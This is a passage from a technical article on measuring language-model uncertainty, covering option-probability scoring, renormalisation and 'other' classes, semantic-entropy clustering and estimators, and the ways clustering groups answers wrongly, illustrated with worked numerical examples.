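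Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the list. When the prompt included the lettered options, text-davinci-003, one of the strongest models, improved from 48% to 65%, but OPT 30B, a model trained only to predict text, fell from 34% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In another test, giving the options without any question raised the average probability on the list from zero to 67%. A high probability on the list therefore mainly shows that the model has recognised the format. The correction of Holtzman and colleagues also became harmful for text-davinci-003 once the options were included, cutting its accuracy from 65% to 53%.

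Showing a model the options can also change the probabilities that an evaluator wants to measure. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the importance of family. A model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7% when the list includes "not at all important", but 75% and 15% when that option is removed, even though the model had given it hardly any probability.

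Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option largely avoids this. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested an online decision model called Jev and found that its yes-probabilities barely changed when the list grew to as many as 128 options. But the option with the highest yes-probability was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% when the model chose directly from the list. The separate probabilities also don't have to add up to one.

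### What renormalising hides

Evaluators often divide each option's probability by the total for the list, so that the results add up to one:

renormalised P(option) = P(option) / Σ P(listed option)

Suppose a model answers a question about its favourite drink with "water" 92% of the time, "tea" 6% and "coffee" 2%. If the list contains only tea and coffee, renormalising gives tea 0.75 and coffee 0.25. A model that says "tea" 75% of the time and "coffee" 25% gets the same score. With tea as the reference answer, the first model's log loss falls from 2.81 to 0.29 only because the list omits "water".

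Renormalising doesn't correct for competition either. In the Paris example, if the list contains only "Paris" and "London", renormalising gives Paris 0.83 instead of the true 0.9, because it divides the probability of "It's Paris" between the two cities.

Recent papers still renormalise. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both raw and renormalised confidence for the chosen letter and uses the renormalised form in its main calibration results. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) retrieves the twenty most likely tokens, keeps those that are option letters and renormalises. If it finds no usable letter, it gives every option the same probability. A reader who sees only the final distribution can't tell whether the model was evenly divided or no usable letter was found.

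*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave almost all its probability to "A", the answer to the quoted question, and only about 5 × 10⁻¹² to the five permitted numbers combined. Renormalising those five probabilities still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

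Across 240 passages and three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.49. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. Guo and colleagues then began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number came next, which raised the AUROC to 0.62. Even so, the Brier loss was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

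A renormalised score can still be useful when the model puts little probability on the listed answers. Guo and colleagues also asked models whether their own answers were true. "True" and "False" together typically received less than a ten-millionth of the probability, yet their renormalised values had an AUROC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. An evaluator should therefore report the total probability on the list and check the score against real outcomes.

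### Adding an "other" class

The evaluator can give the leftover probability to a class called "other" instead of renormalising. The drinks example then has tea at 0.06, coffee at 0.02 and other at 0.92. The list is now exhaustive, and the probability of tea is no longer inflated.

But "other" treats everything off the list as one answer. Suppose a second model gives tea and coffee the same probabilities and spreads the remaining 0.92 evenly over 92 other drinks. With the "other" class, both models have an entropy of 0.32 nats. The true entropy is 0.32 for the first model and 4.48 for the second, because the merged figure omits

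P(other) × (entropy of the answers within "other")

For the second model, this is 0.92 × ln 92 = 4.16. Merging answers also hides differences between models. If one model gives 0.92 to water and another gives 0.92 to milk, their total variation is 0.92, but it is zero when computed on the merged list.

"Other" also collects unlisted wordings of the listed answers. In the Paris example, it would have a probability of 0.4, all of which should count toward Paris. The evaluator has to look at some sampled answers to find out what "Other" contains.

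Evaluators can also add "none of the above" to the list, but how often a model picks it is a poor measure of the probability the model gives to unlisted answers. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions, told models that there might be no valid option, and penalised invalid choices. The models still chose a wrong option 9.9% to 52.2% of the time. In a similar test of eleven models, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) found rates from 12% to 97.5%.

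Offering "Unknown" as an option can also make models abstain on questions they would otherwise answer correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added it to true-or-false questions. Models chose it on many questions they had previously answered correctly, so accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding it to multiple-choice questions made little difference.

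Evaluators learn more if the model can also write its own answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) let eight models write their own recommendation if they rejected the listed ones. The models did so in 19% of responses about escalation and 39% of those on other topics. Most of these recommendations combined listed options or attached conditions to them. Only these written answers showed that the original lists were neither exhaustive nor clearly mutually exclusive.

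### Option probabilities and free answers

The first token of a reply may not reveal which option a model will choose. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "A" as the start of "A possible answer could be C". In its tests, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was an option letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, and the right letter on 6.4%. The model still scored 63.1% when the evaluator compared only the probabilities of the option letters. Beginning the reply with a phrase that ends "my answer is:" raised the share of valid letters from 9.5% to 99.3%, but Phi-4-14B reached only 41.2%.

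With this phrase in place, accuracy was often close to that of free-text replies which a second model had matched to the options. But similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two methods agree on individual questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this with difficult mathematics problems. They marked Qwen2.5-7B's free answers with reliable rules and compared the marks with those from other methods. Their measure of agreement, Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

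| Method | Agreement with marked free answers (π) |
|---|---|
| Probability of each option's text, options hidden | 0.07 |
| Choice from visible options | 0.26 |
| Separate true-or-false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| Small language model compares the free answer with the reference | 0.97 |

The separate verdicts gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from comparing free answers with the reference, although the two methods agreed much less closely on individual questions. When the model could see the options, 85% of the disagreements were questions it got right only in multiple-choice form. The near-zero result for option probabilities may be partly because the model had no chance to reason before answering. These comparisons cover only whether answers were marked right or wrong, so they don't show whether an option with a probability of 0.7 would appear in 70% of free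 answers.

More recent chatbots also do better when they are given answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same 150 news questions to six chatbots with and without options. They answered 86.9% correctly with options and about 70% to 71% without. The comparisons between chatbots were consistent across the two forms, whereas Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank on two harder science and general-knowledge tests.

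Many multiple-choice questions can't be asked without their options. "Which of these animals is a mammal?" has one right answer among four options but thousands without them. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single right answer. This removed more than half of the questions, and those that remained leaned towards science and mathematics.

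## How does clustering build a list of answers from samples?

A list of answers written in advance may leave out some answers, or some wordings of the answers it includes. Semantic clustering instead samples several free-form answers from the model, groups those that mean the same thing, and uses the groups as the list. Many later methods build on the procedure that Kuhn and colleagues published in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues revised in 2024.

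A cluster is a group of sampled strings that a procedure has classified as the same answer. It is only an estimate of an answer class, because the class also contains wordings of that answer that weren't sampled.

### The algorithm

Both versions compare answers by bidirectional entailment, meaning that two answers count as the same if each entails the other. One text entails another if a reader can infer the second from the first. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, so they count as the same answer. "It opened in May 1889" entails "It opened in 1889", but the second doesn't entail the first, so they count as different answers.

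The procedure has six steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing cluster. A second model judges whether each of the two answers entails the other.
4. If both entailments hold, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster matches, open a new one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every answer has a cluster.
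5. Add up the probabilities of the strings in each cluster.
6. Compute the entropy of the cluster probabilities.

The result is the semantic entropy of the model's answers to that question.

The judge's input has to include the question, so Kuhn and colleagues attach it to each answer before comparing the answers.

Comparing a new answer with only one member of each cluster saves a lot of work. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ in meaning. Each comparison takes two runs of the judge, one per direction, so ten answers take between 18 and 90 runs. In practice there are few clusters. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.9 clusters among ten answers when the model answered correctly and 3.9 when it didn't.

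The shortcut is valid only if sameness is transitive, meaning that an answer matching the first member of a cluster also matches the rest. A real judge makes mistakes and sometimes accepts near-matches, so the clusters can depend on the order of the comparisons, as Kuhn and colleagues concede. They inspected the outputs and found that this was not a noticeable problem.

### Choosing the samples and the judge

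Kuhn and colleagues tested up to twenty samples per question and used ten, because more did not significantly improve the score. In a blog post about the 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues say about five are enough. They estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

Sampling settings also affect the semantic entropy. In the Paris example, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, sampling at temperature 1 gives a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces it to 0.11. Nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.9 removes London and reduces the entropy to zero.

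The prompt affects how much the samples vary in wording. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a brief but complete sentence, which leaves room for many phrasings of one answer. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) asked for the briefest possible answer, which makes clustering easier.

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large as the judge. It is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which reads two texts and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. DeBERTa-large is small compared with most chatbots, and Kuhn and colleagues say one comparison takes less time than generating a single token from the model they were testing.

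For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues compared meanings with a general language model, GPT-3.5. They gave it the question and a pair of answers, and asked for one of the same three labels. They chose GPT-3.5 because its labels agreed well with human raters' judgments, though it costs more per comparison than an NLI model.

They went back to DeBERTa for short answers about people's biographies. Because it missed somewhat more true entailments than the GPT models, they loosened the test: two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This test is not transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a model gives "1889", "March 1889" and "May 1889" as dates for the opening of the Eiffel Tower. If "1889" comes first, the other two match it and all three form one cluster, with an entropy of zero. If "March 1889"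 comes first, "1889" joins it but "May 1889" starts a second cluster, and counting each answer equally gives an entropy of 0.64. The strict test gives three clusters in any order.

### How much of the entropy is wording?

In the Paris example, the entropy falls from 0.94 nats over strings to 0.33 over answer classes. The grouping rule for entropy accounts for the difference exactly:

H(strings) = H(classes) + Σ P(c) × H(strings within c)

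The sum runs over all classes. If a string s belongs to class c, then P(s) = P(c) × P(s | c), so −ln P(s) = −ln P(c) − ln P(s | c). Averaging both sides over the model's answers gives the rule.

Within the Paris class, "Paris" makes up 5/9 of the probability and "It's Paris" makes up 4/9, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. The class has a probability of 0.9, so its wording contributes 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62 nats. London has only one wording and contributes nothing. About two thirds of the original 0.94 nats was therefore uncertainty about how to say "Paris".

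A model that always answers Paris, but in a hundred equally likely wordings, has an entropy of 4.61 nats over strings and zero over classes. A model that is equally likely to answer "Paris" or "Rome", with one wording for each, has an entropy of 0.69 nats by either measure. Entropy over strings therefore makes the first model look far less certain than the second, even though the first always gives the same answer.

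The rule, also used to calculate the entropy hidden inside an "other" class, applies to any grouping, right or wrong. A judge that wrongly merged Paris with London would remove the remaining 0.33 nats, and one that failed to match "Paris" with "It's Paris" would leave all 0.94.

### Clustering as a function

Nakkiran and colleagues describe grouping in a more general way. They define a function B that takes a question x and a string s and returns one of K classes, where K can be as large as necessary. The probability of class k is then

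P(k | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every string s for which B(x, s) = k.

A function returns exactly one class for every string, so the classes are mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive. Scores that sum over all answers need both properties. The function could group strings by something other than meaning, such as language, and the formula would still give a valid distribution. A model can be well calibrated for one function and badly calibrated for another.

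*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) first allows a string to belong partly to several classes, then follows Kuhn and colleagues in assigning each string to only one.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that the mapping is irreversible, since the class no longer shows which wording the model used. They also note that the set of meanings is finite in practice, because it comes from a finite set of outputs.

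The clustering algorithm doesn't quite provide such a function. It assigns a cluster to each string in the sample, but it must run the comparisons again to place any other string. The cluster numbers can also change between runs, so cluster 1 could be Paris in one run and London in the next. A procedure that labels each answer separately, such as extracting the word "Paris", comes closer to a true function.

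### Estimating semantic entropy

After clustering the samples, the evaluator needs each cluster's probability to estimate the semantic entropy (SE) over all answer classes. But the samples contain only some of the strings in each class they cover, and they may miss other classes entirely.

In the 2023 paper, Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging over clusters:

SE ≈ −(1/m) Σ ln P(Cᵢ)

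Here m is the number of clusters and P(Cᵢ) is the summed probability of the strings in cluster i. The formula as written is biased, although Kuhn and colleagues call the estimator unbiased. Entropy is an average of −ln P over the model's answers, so if the Paris cluster has probability 0.9 and the London cluster 0.1, Paris should count nine times as much. The formula counts them equally and gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20 nats, while the true value is 0.33.

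The formula's result can even rise when the true entropy falls. If Paris rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and London falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the true entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.06, while the formula's result rises from 1.20 to 2.31. For probabilities that add up to one, the result is never less than ln m, the highest entropy that m clusters can have. The formula can still be a useful warning sign, because more clusters usually mean a higher result, and the result is close to zero when there is only one cluster and it is likely.

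An evaluator can sample a cluster by sampling a string from the language model and looking up the string's cluster. This answers Aichberger and colleagues' objection that the 2023 method requires samples of clusters, whereas a language model produces only strings. The formula also uses P(Cᵢ), the total probability of every wording of the answer, which is harder to obtain because the sample contains only some of these wordings.

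Farquhar and colleagues changed the formula in 2024. They divide each cluster's probability by the total for all clusters and weight the logarithms accordingly:

P̂(Cᵢ) = P(Cᵢ) / Σ P(Cⱼ)

SE ≈ −Σ P̂(Cᵢ) ln P̂(Cᵢ)

This gives the correct 0.33 for the Paris example if all three strings are in the sample. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say that the new formula works much better in practice, though the two formulas should have the same expected value. But the expected values differ if both sums run over distinct clusters, as the Paris example shows.

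In this version, the evaluator should add each distinct string's probability only once. Suppose that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and appear five times, four times and once in ten samples. Adding each string once gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London. Raveendran and colleagues instead write the sum over all sampled responses. Taken literally, this gives 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.1 for Paris and 0.1 for London. After rescaling, Paris has 0.976 and the entropy is 0.11. Common strings appear more often and also have a greater weight each time, so on average this squares their probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 does.

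The third version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each cluster:

P̂(Cᵢ) = (samples in cluster i) / (all samples)

This is a plug-in estimate. It works for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, and repeated strings cause no difficulty because the estimate counts every occurrence. In the sample above, nine of the ten answers mean Paris and one means London, so the entropy is again 0.33. But another sample of ten might include no London answers or two, which would give an entropy of zero or 0.50.

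Token probabilities remove this variation once every string has appeared, but they can't reveal a string that hasn't. About 35% of sets of ten contain no London, and both versions then give zero. Averaged over many sets, the count-based estimate is 0.27 and the one based on token probabilities is 0.21, so both are too low. (Token probabilities do worse on average here because the counts sometimes overstate London's share, which partly makes up for the sets that miss it.)

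Aichberger and colleagues try to use importance sampling to make rare answers appear more often. They draw strings from an altered distribution q and weight each string s by P(s)/q(s) to correct for the change. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "London" 10%, but q produces each half of the time. Each "London" then has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each "Paris" 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If ten samples contain five of each, the weighted shares are 0.1 for "London" and 0.9 for "Paris", which match the model's own probabilities.

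To find alternative answers, the method uses an NLI model to identify the tokens that matter most to the meaning of a first answer. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" keeps the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it. The method makes substitutions that change the meaning and are reasonably likely under the language model, then has the language model complete the sentence. Calculating the weights requires token probabilities, so the method doesn't work with models that don't provide them.

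### Length normalisation

Farquhar and colleagues' main estimator uses the length-normalised values described earlier instead of raw string probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this correction as assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on sentence length. The assumption is sometimes roughly right, but on trivia questions with short reference answers, a long answer may well be a sign of real uncertainty. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests, length normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, where questions about supplied passages have both short and long answers, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all the answers are short.

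The correction makes renormalisation necessary. In the Paris example, suppose that "Paris" and "London" each take two tokens, including the end marker, and "It's Paris" takes four. The length-normalised values are

- "Paris": 0.5^(1/2) = 0.71
- "It's Paris": 0.4^(1/4) = 0.80
- "London": 0.1^(1/2) = 0.32

The Paris cluster now totals 1.50, which can't be a probability. Because ln 1.50 is positive, the cluster's term, −1.50 × ln 1.50, is negative, and the whole "entropy" comes to −0.25 nats. Dividing each cluster's total by the overall total of 1.82 gives Paris 0.83 and London 0.17, with an entropy of 0.46 nats.

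Renormalising doesn't recover the model's original distribution, in which London has a probability of 0.10, not 0.17, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. More samples won't correct this, because the calculation already includes all three strings. Farquhar and colleagues state that the count-based version converges to the main estimator as the number of samples grows. This is true for raw string probabilities, but in this example the count-based estimate converges to 0.33 while the length-normalised one stays at 0.46.

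The distortion also inflates the weight of rare strings. A string of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 0.001 but a length-normalised value of 0.5. If the string appears in the sample, it weighs almost as much as a common answer.

The table gives the result of each method for the ten samples above (five "Paris", four "It's Paris" and one "London").

| Method | Entropy (nats) |
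|---|---|
| True semantic entropy | 0.33 |
| 2023 formula, averaging over clusters | 1.20 |
| 2024 formula, raw probabilities, each string once | 0.33 |
| 2024 formula, raw probabilities, repeats included | 0.11 |
| 2024 formula, length-normalised, each string once | 0.46 |
| Count-based version | 0.33 |

Researchers still disagree about these choices. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses both length normalisation and the 2024 formula. Raveendran and colleagues use the 2024 formula with raw probabilities. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) argues against renormalising. If a model spreads its probability over many answers, every cluster has a small total, but renormalising can give one of them a large share and make the model look confident. The paper therefore keeps the raw totals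 and discards clusters below 0.1, which removes over 70% of the clusters.

A small raw total can also mean that the model has many ways of wording the same answer. If a model always answers Paris but spreads that answer evenly over a thousand wordings, the twenty samples used in the paper cover at most twenty of them. The cluster's raw total is then at most 0.02, so the threshold removes it. Either renormalising or counting samples would give the correct probability of 1.

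### Other ways to form clusters

Nakkiran and colleagues start by reducing each response to a short standard form. For answers in full sentences, they ask a language model, Qwen3-14B, to return only the core answer. They tell it to spell out abbreviations, write numbers as digits, put full dates in a standard format and never add missing information. Software then removes differences in capital letters and spaces. "The capital is Paris." and "It's Paris" both become "paris".

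For mathematical problems, clustering requires little more than extracting and standardising the final answer. If a response ends with a line such as "My answer is: 72", software can extract the number without a second model and ignore the reasoning before it. Two responses belong in the same cluster if their standardised answers are identical, so the order of comparison doesn't affect the result.

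Other questions need a further step, because extraction can still leave different wordings of the same answer, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". Nakkiran and colleagues show the same language model the question and two short answers, and ask it whether the answers agree, yes or no. This takes one run per comparison instead of the two that bidirectional entailment requires, but it doesn't check whether swapping the order of the answers would change the verdict.

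Extraction requires one model run per response and produces labels that a person can read and check. It works only if the answer has a short core, and its rules can discard important information. One rule is to keep only the most precise part of a location, so "Seattle, Washington" becomes "Seattle", but "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" would both become "Portland".

Embeddings can replace pairwise judgements. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and similar texts should have vectors that are close together. The model processes each answer once, so ten answers need ten runs instead of up to 90, and ordinary arithmetic gives the distances between the vectors.

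Raveendran and colleagues use these distances to form clusters. They join each answer to its question, embed the combined text with a model called SimCSE, and scale every vector to length one. They then apply K-medoids, an algorithm that picks K of the answers as centres and assigns each remaining answer to the nearest centre, to keep the distances to the centres small. Each centre is a real answer, which an evaluator can read to see what the cluster is about.

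The number of clusters isn't known in advance, so the method tries values of K from two upwards. It rejects any grouping in which some cluster is too loose, meaning that the average distance from its members to the centre exceeds a threshold. For the others, it calculates the Davies–Bouldin index:

DB = (1/K) Σ max (Sᵢ + Sⱼ)/Mᵢⱼ

Here Sᵢ is the spread of cluster i, Mᵢⱼ is the distance between clusters i and j, and the maximum selects the cluster j that is hardest to separate from i. A low value means the clusters are tight and far apart. The method stops adding clusters when doing so barely improves the index. If there is no clear stopping point, it uses the grouping with the lowest index.

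The resulting uncertainty scores identified wrong answers about as well as those from entailment clustering, and often slightly better. But the method has a weakness with very consistent models. As Raveendran and colleagues describe it, it puts all the answers in a single cluster only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise starts its search at two clusters. Ten answers that all mean Paris but are worded in two different ways would therefore normally form at least two clusters and have positive entropy.

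The thresholds also need tuning. Raveendran and colleagues chose them separately for each combination of model and question set, by testing which values best separated right answers from wrong ones. This requires questions with known answers, which entailment clustering does not need. The average limit on looseness ranged from 0.11 to 0.23 across models. For vectors of length one, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, so the clusters have to be very tight.

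A more basic problem with ordinary embeddings is that they may place "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" close together, because the two answers share their topic and nearly all their words. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) train an embedding model to tell such answers apart. They argue that researchers have worked mostly on calculating uncertainty from a set of comparisons and too little on the comparisons themselves.

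The training data needs no human judgements about meaning. Llama-3.1-8B generated several answers to each question, and another language model marked each answer as right or wrong against a reference. The method assumes that two right answers to a question mean the same thing, and that a right and a wrong answer mean different things. Pairs of wrong answers are no use because they may or may not mean the same thing.

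Each training example consists of two right answers, a and b, and a wrong one, w. The model reads each answer together with the question, and the training minimises

loss = max(0, sim(a, w) − sim(a, b) + 0.2)

where sim is the cosine similarity. If the right answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the wrong one has 0.8 with a, the loss is 0.1 and the training pushes w away. If sim(a, w) falls to 0.5, the loss is zero and the example has no further effect. Because w answers the same question, it usually resembles a in topic and structure, so the model has to learn to attend to the fact that differs.

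The assumption about right answers fails for questions that have several. If the question is to name a prime number, "2" and "3" are both right but different. Training on such questions would teach the model to merge different answers.

The trained model returns a similarity for each pair of answers, so an evaluator who wants clusters must still decide how similar two answers have to be to share one. Some methods avoid this decision by computing an uncertainty score directly from the similarities. One is kernel language entropy, which Hoche and colleagues include in their tests. Such a score can rank questions by uncertainty, but it doesn't assign a probability to each answer, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate log loss, Brier loss or total variation.

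## When do clustering methods group answers wrongly?

A score that uses cluster probabilities can be wrong if the clusters are wrong. A method can split answers with the same meaning across several clusters, which makes the entropy too high, or merge answers with different meanings into one cluster, which makes it too low. In the Paris example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The next table shows how each mistake affects the score when "Paris" is the reference answer.

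| Clusters | Entropy (nats) | Largest cluster's share | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| "Paris" and "It's Paris" split | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "London" merged with the Paris answers | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Paris" alone, "It's Paris" merged with "London" | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last row has both mistakes. It has the right number of clusters, so counting clusters wouldn't reveal the problem.

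Splitting answers that share a meaning can distort the entropy more than merging answers that differ. If nine of ten sampled answers mean Paris and one means London, the entropy should be 0.33 nats. Putting each answer in its own cluster raises it to 2.30, while merging all ten lowers it to 0. But merging also makes wrong answers count as right, since a London answer in the Paris cluster adds to the probability of Paris.

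If splitting answers with the same meaning into separate clusters raises every entropy by the same amount, log loss and calibration error change but AUROC doesn't, because it depends only on how the scores rank the questions. Splitting also tends to be worse for models that vary their wording more, so such a model can look less certain than one with more consistent wording, even if both give the same answers equally often.

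Upward and downward errors in the entropy can cancel out. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that splitting answers with the same meaning raises the entropy, while the plug-in estimate from a small sample is too low on average. An entropy that looks about right is therefore weak evidence that the clusters are right.

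### How fine should the classes be?

Sometimes a question doesn't settle which answers count as the same, so nobody can say whether a method has grouped them wrongly. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the answers "1998" and "1 October 1998". Strict bidirectional entailment puts them in different clusters, because the year doesn't entail the full date. Separating them is wrong if the question asks for the year, but reasonable if it asks for the exact day. If the question only asks "when", either grouping is defensible.

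Whether a method clusters a less specific answer with a more specific one makes a large difference to the entropy and the Brier loss. If a model answers "1998" six times and "1 October 1998" four times, the entropy is 0.67 nats with two clusters and zero with one. If the reference answer is "1 October 1998", the Brier loss is 0.72 with two clusters and zero with one.

Putting "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate classes also creates a logical problem, because the classes in an answer space must be mutually exclusive and both answers can be true at once. A score that treats them as incompatible penalises the model for giving less detail as if it had named the wrong day.

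The remedy is to set the level of detail before sampling. The evaluator can ask for it in the question, as Chandak and colleagues did when they asked for a person's full name, or use software to reduce every date to its year. Each date then belongs to exactly one class, but the score no longer measures whether the model gets the day right.

An evaluator who cares about both the exact date and the year can ask for full dates and compute the entropy twice, once over dates and once over years. If a model answers "1 October 1998" half the time and "5 May 1998" the other half, the entropy is 0.69 nats over dates and zero over years. By the grouping rule, the difference is the model's average uncertainty about the date once the year is known.

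### Extra words and extra claims

Entailment compares everything two texts say, but two answers are the same if they agree on the point in question. So a long answer and a short one can fail the entailment test even though both are right.

Hoche and colleagues used NLI models to score the similarity of 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of ..." The average score was only 0.29. If the scores run from 0 to 1, an average that low means at least 42% of the pairs scored below 0.5. The average was 0.27 on another 1,000 pairs, each pairing a full sentence with a bare reference answer such as "Paris".

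The averages show that a change in length alone can cause clustering to separate answers with the same meaning. They don't measure how often clustering goes wrong on ordinary samples, because Hoche and colleagues chose these pairs to expose a weakness.

Long answers often include extra claims. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) asked a model for the capital of Australia. Several answers correctly named Canberra but added invented details, such as a wrong region or made-up statistics. The normalised entropy (the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of samples) reached its maximum of 1.0, although the answers agreed almost unanimously on the capital. With the paper's usual ten samples, this corresponds to ten separate clusters and an entropy of 2.30 nats.

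As Pishehvar and colleagues point out, the NLI model was right about these pairs, because a short answer doesn't entail the extra claims in a long one. The high entropy is also of some use, since a model that invents a different history of Canberra each time is unreliable about that history. But it is the wrong measure of how sure the model is of the capital.

The looser test that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies would only partly help. It requires entailment in just one direction, so it would match "Canberra" with "Canberra, a city of 900,000 people". But it also rejects contradictions, so it would still separate "Canberra, a city of 900,000 people" from "Canberra, a city of two million people".

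Pishehvar and colleagues' software shortens each response before comparing it, keeping either the number or the last sentence. This takes little compute, but the last sentence may be an invented detail rather than the answer, as in "The capital is Canberra. It lies on the west coast." Using a language model to extract the core answer, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, avoids this problem but requires one extra run per response.

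Hoche and colleagues address the same fault with the embedding model described in the previous section, which encodes each answer together with the question and learns to ignore differences that don't affect correctness. Replacing the usual comparisons in existing uncertainty methods with this model improved results in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method without it. This is indirect evidence of better grouping, because AUROC measures how well the scores identify wrong answers, not whether the clusters are correct.

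Adding the question to the NLI model's input, as Kuhn and colleagues do, can cause answers with the same meaning to be split into different clusters. Pishehvar and colleagues tried a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" and found that it lowered the entailment probabilities even for answers with almost identical wording. They attribute this to the format, which differs from the NLI model's training text. They now leave the question out by default, as do McCabe and colleagues.

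Leaving out the question causes a different problem because "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris." Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by asking the model to answer in complete sentences, which repeat the relevant part of the question.

### Small differences that matter

Clustering methods tend to merge answers wrongly when the answers share most of their words but differ in the one that matters. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and rewrote each one with only the key fact changed. An ordinary sentence embedding model gave the contradictory pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91. In their test of a language model's internal representations, pairs that end in the same words, such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", had an average similarity of 0.87.

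A method that joins all answers with a similarity above 0.9 would merge many contradictory pairs. Raising the threshold separates more of these pairs but also splits more paraphrases. If the similarities of paraphrases and contradictions overlap, no threshold avoids both mistakes. Avoiding both requires a different comparison, such as an entailment test or the embedding model of Hoche and colleagues.

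Numbers are especially easy to group wrongly, because different values such as "1887" and "1889" can differ by only one character. The safest method is to extract the number, convert it to a standard unit and compare values instead of text. "1.5 km" then matches "1,500 metres" but not "1,600 metres". Dates need a standard format too, but software can't always tell which date was meant. "10/1/1998" is 1 October in the United States and 10 January in Britain, so it is better to ask for the month as a word.

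Exact comparison is too strict for estimates. If a model says that a city has 2.01 million people and then 2.02 million, most evaluators would want to count these as the same answer. The obvious solution is to allow a margin, like the 10% that Chi and colleagues allow when they compare a forecast with the true value. This works well for marking because every forecast is compared with the same number. It works badly for clustering:

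- 100 matches 109, and 109 matches 118, but 100 doesn't match 118.
- 110.5 differs from 100 by 10.5% of the smaller number but only 9.5% of the larger one, so the result depends on which answer comes first.

Rounding gives proper classes, because every number rounds to exactly one value. Rounding to the nearest ten turns the three numbers in the first example into 100, 110 and 120. But it also puts 114.9 and 115.1 in different classes, although they are almost equal. When the size of an error matters, an evaluator may do better to report the spread of the numbers, such as their standard deviation, instead of clustering them.

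### Program code

The NLI models that wrongly separate long answers from short ones also wrongly group programs together. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. For each problem, they collected eleven programs from each model and grouped them with a DeBERTa NLI model, which put all eleven in one cluster on more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems.

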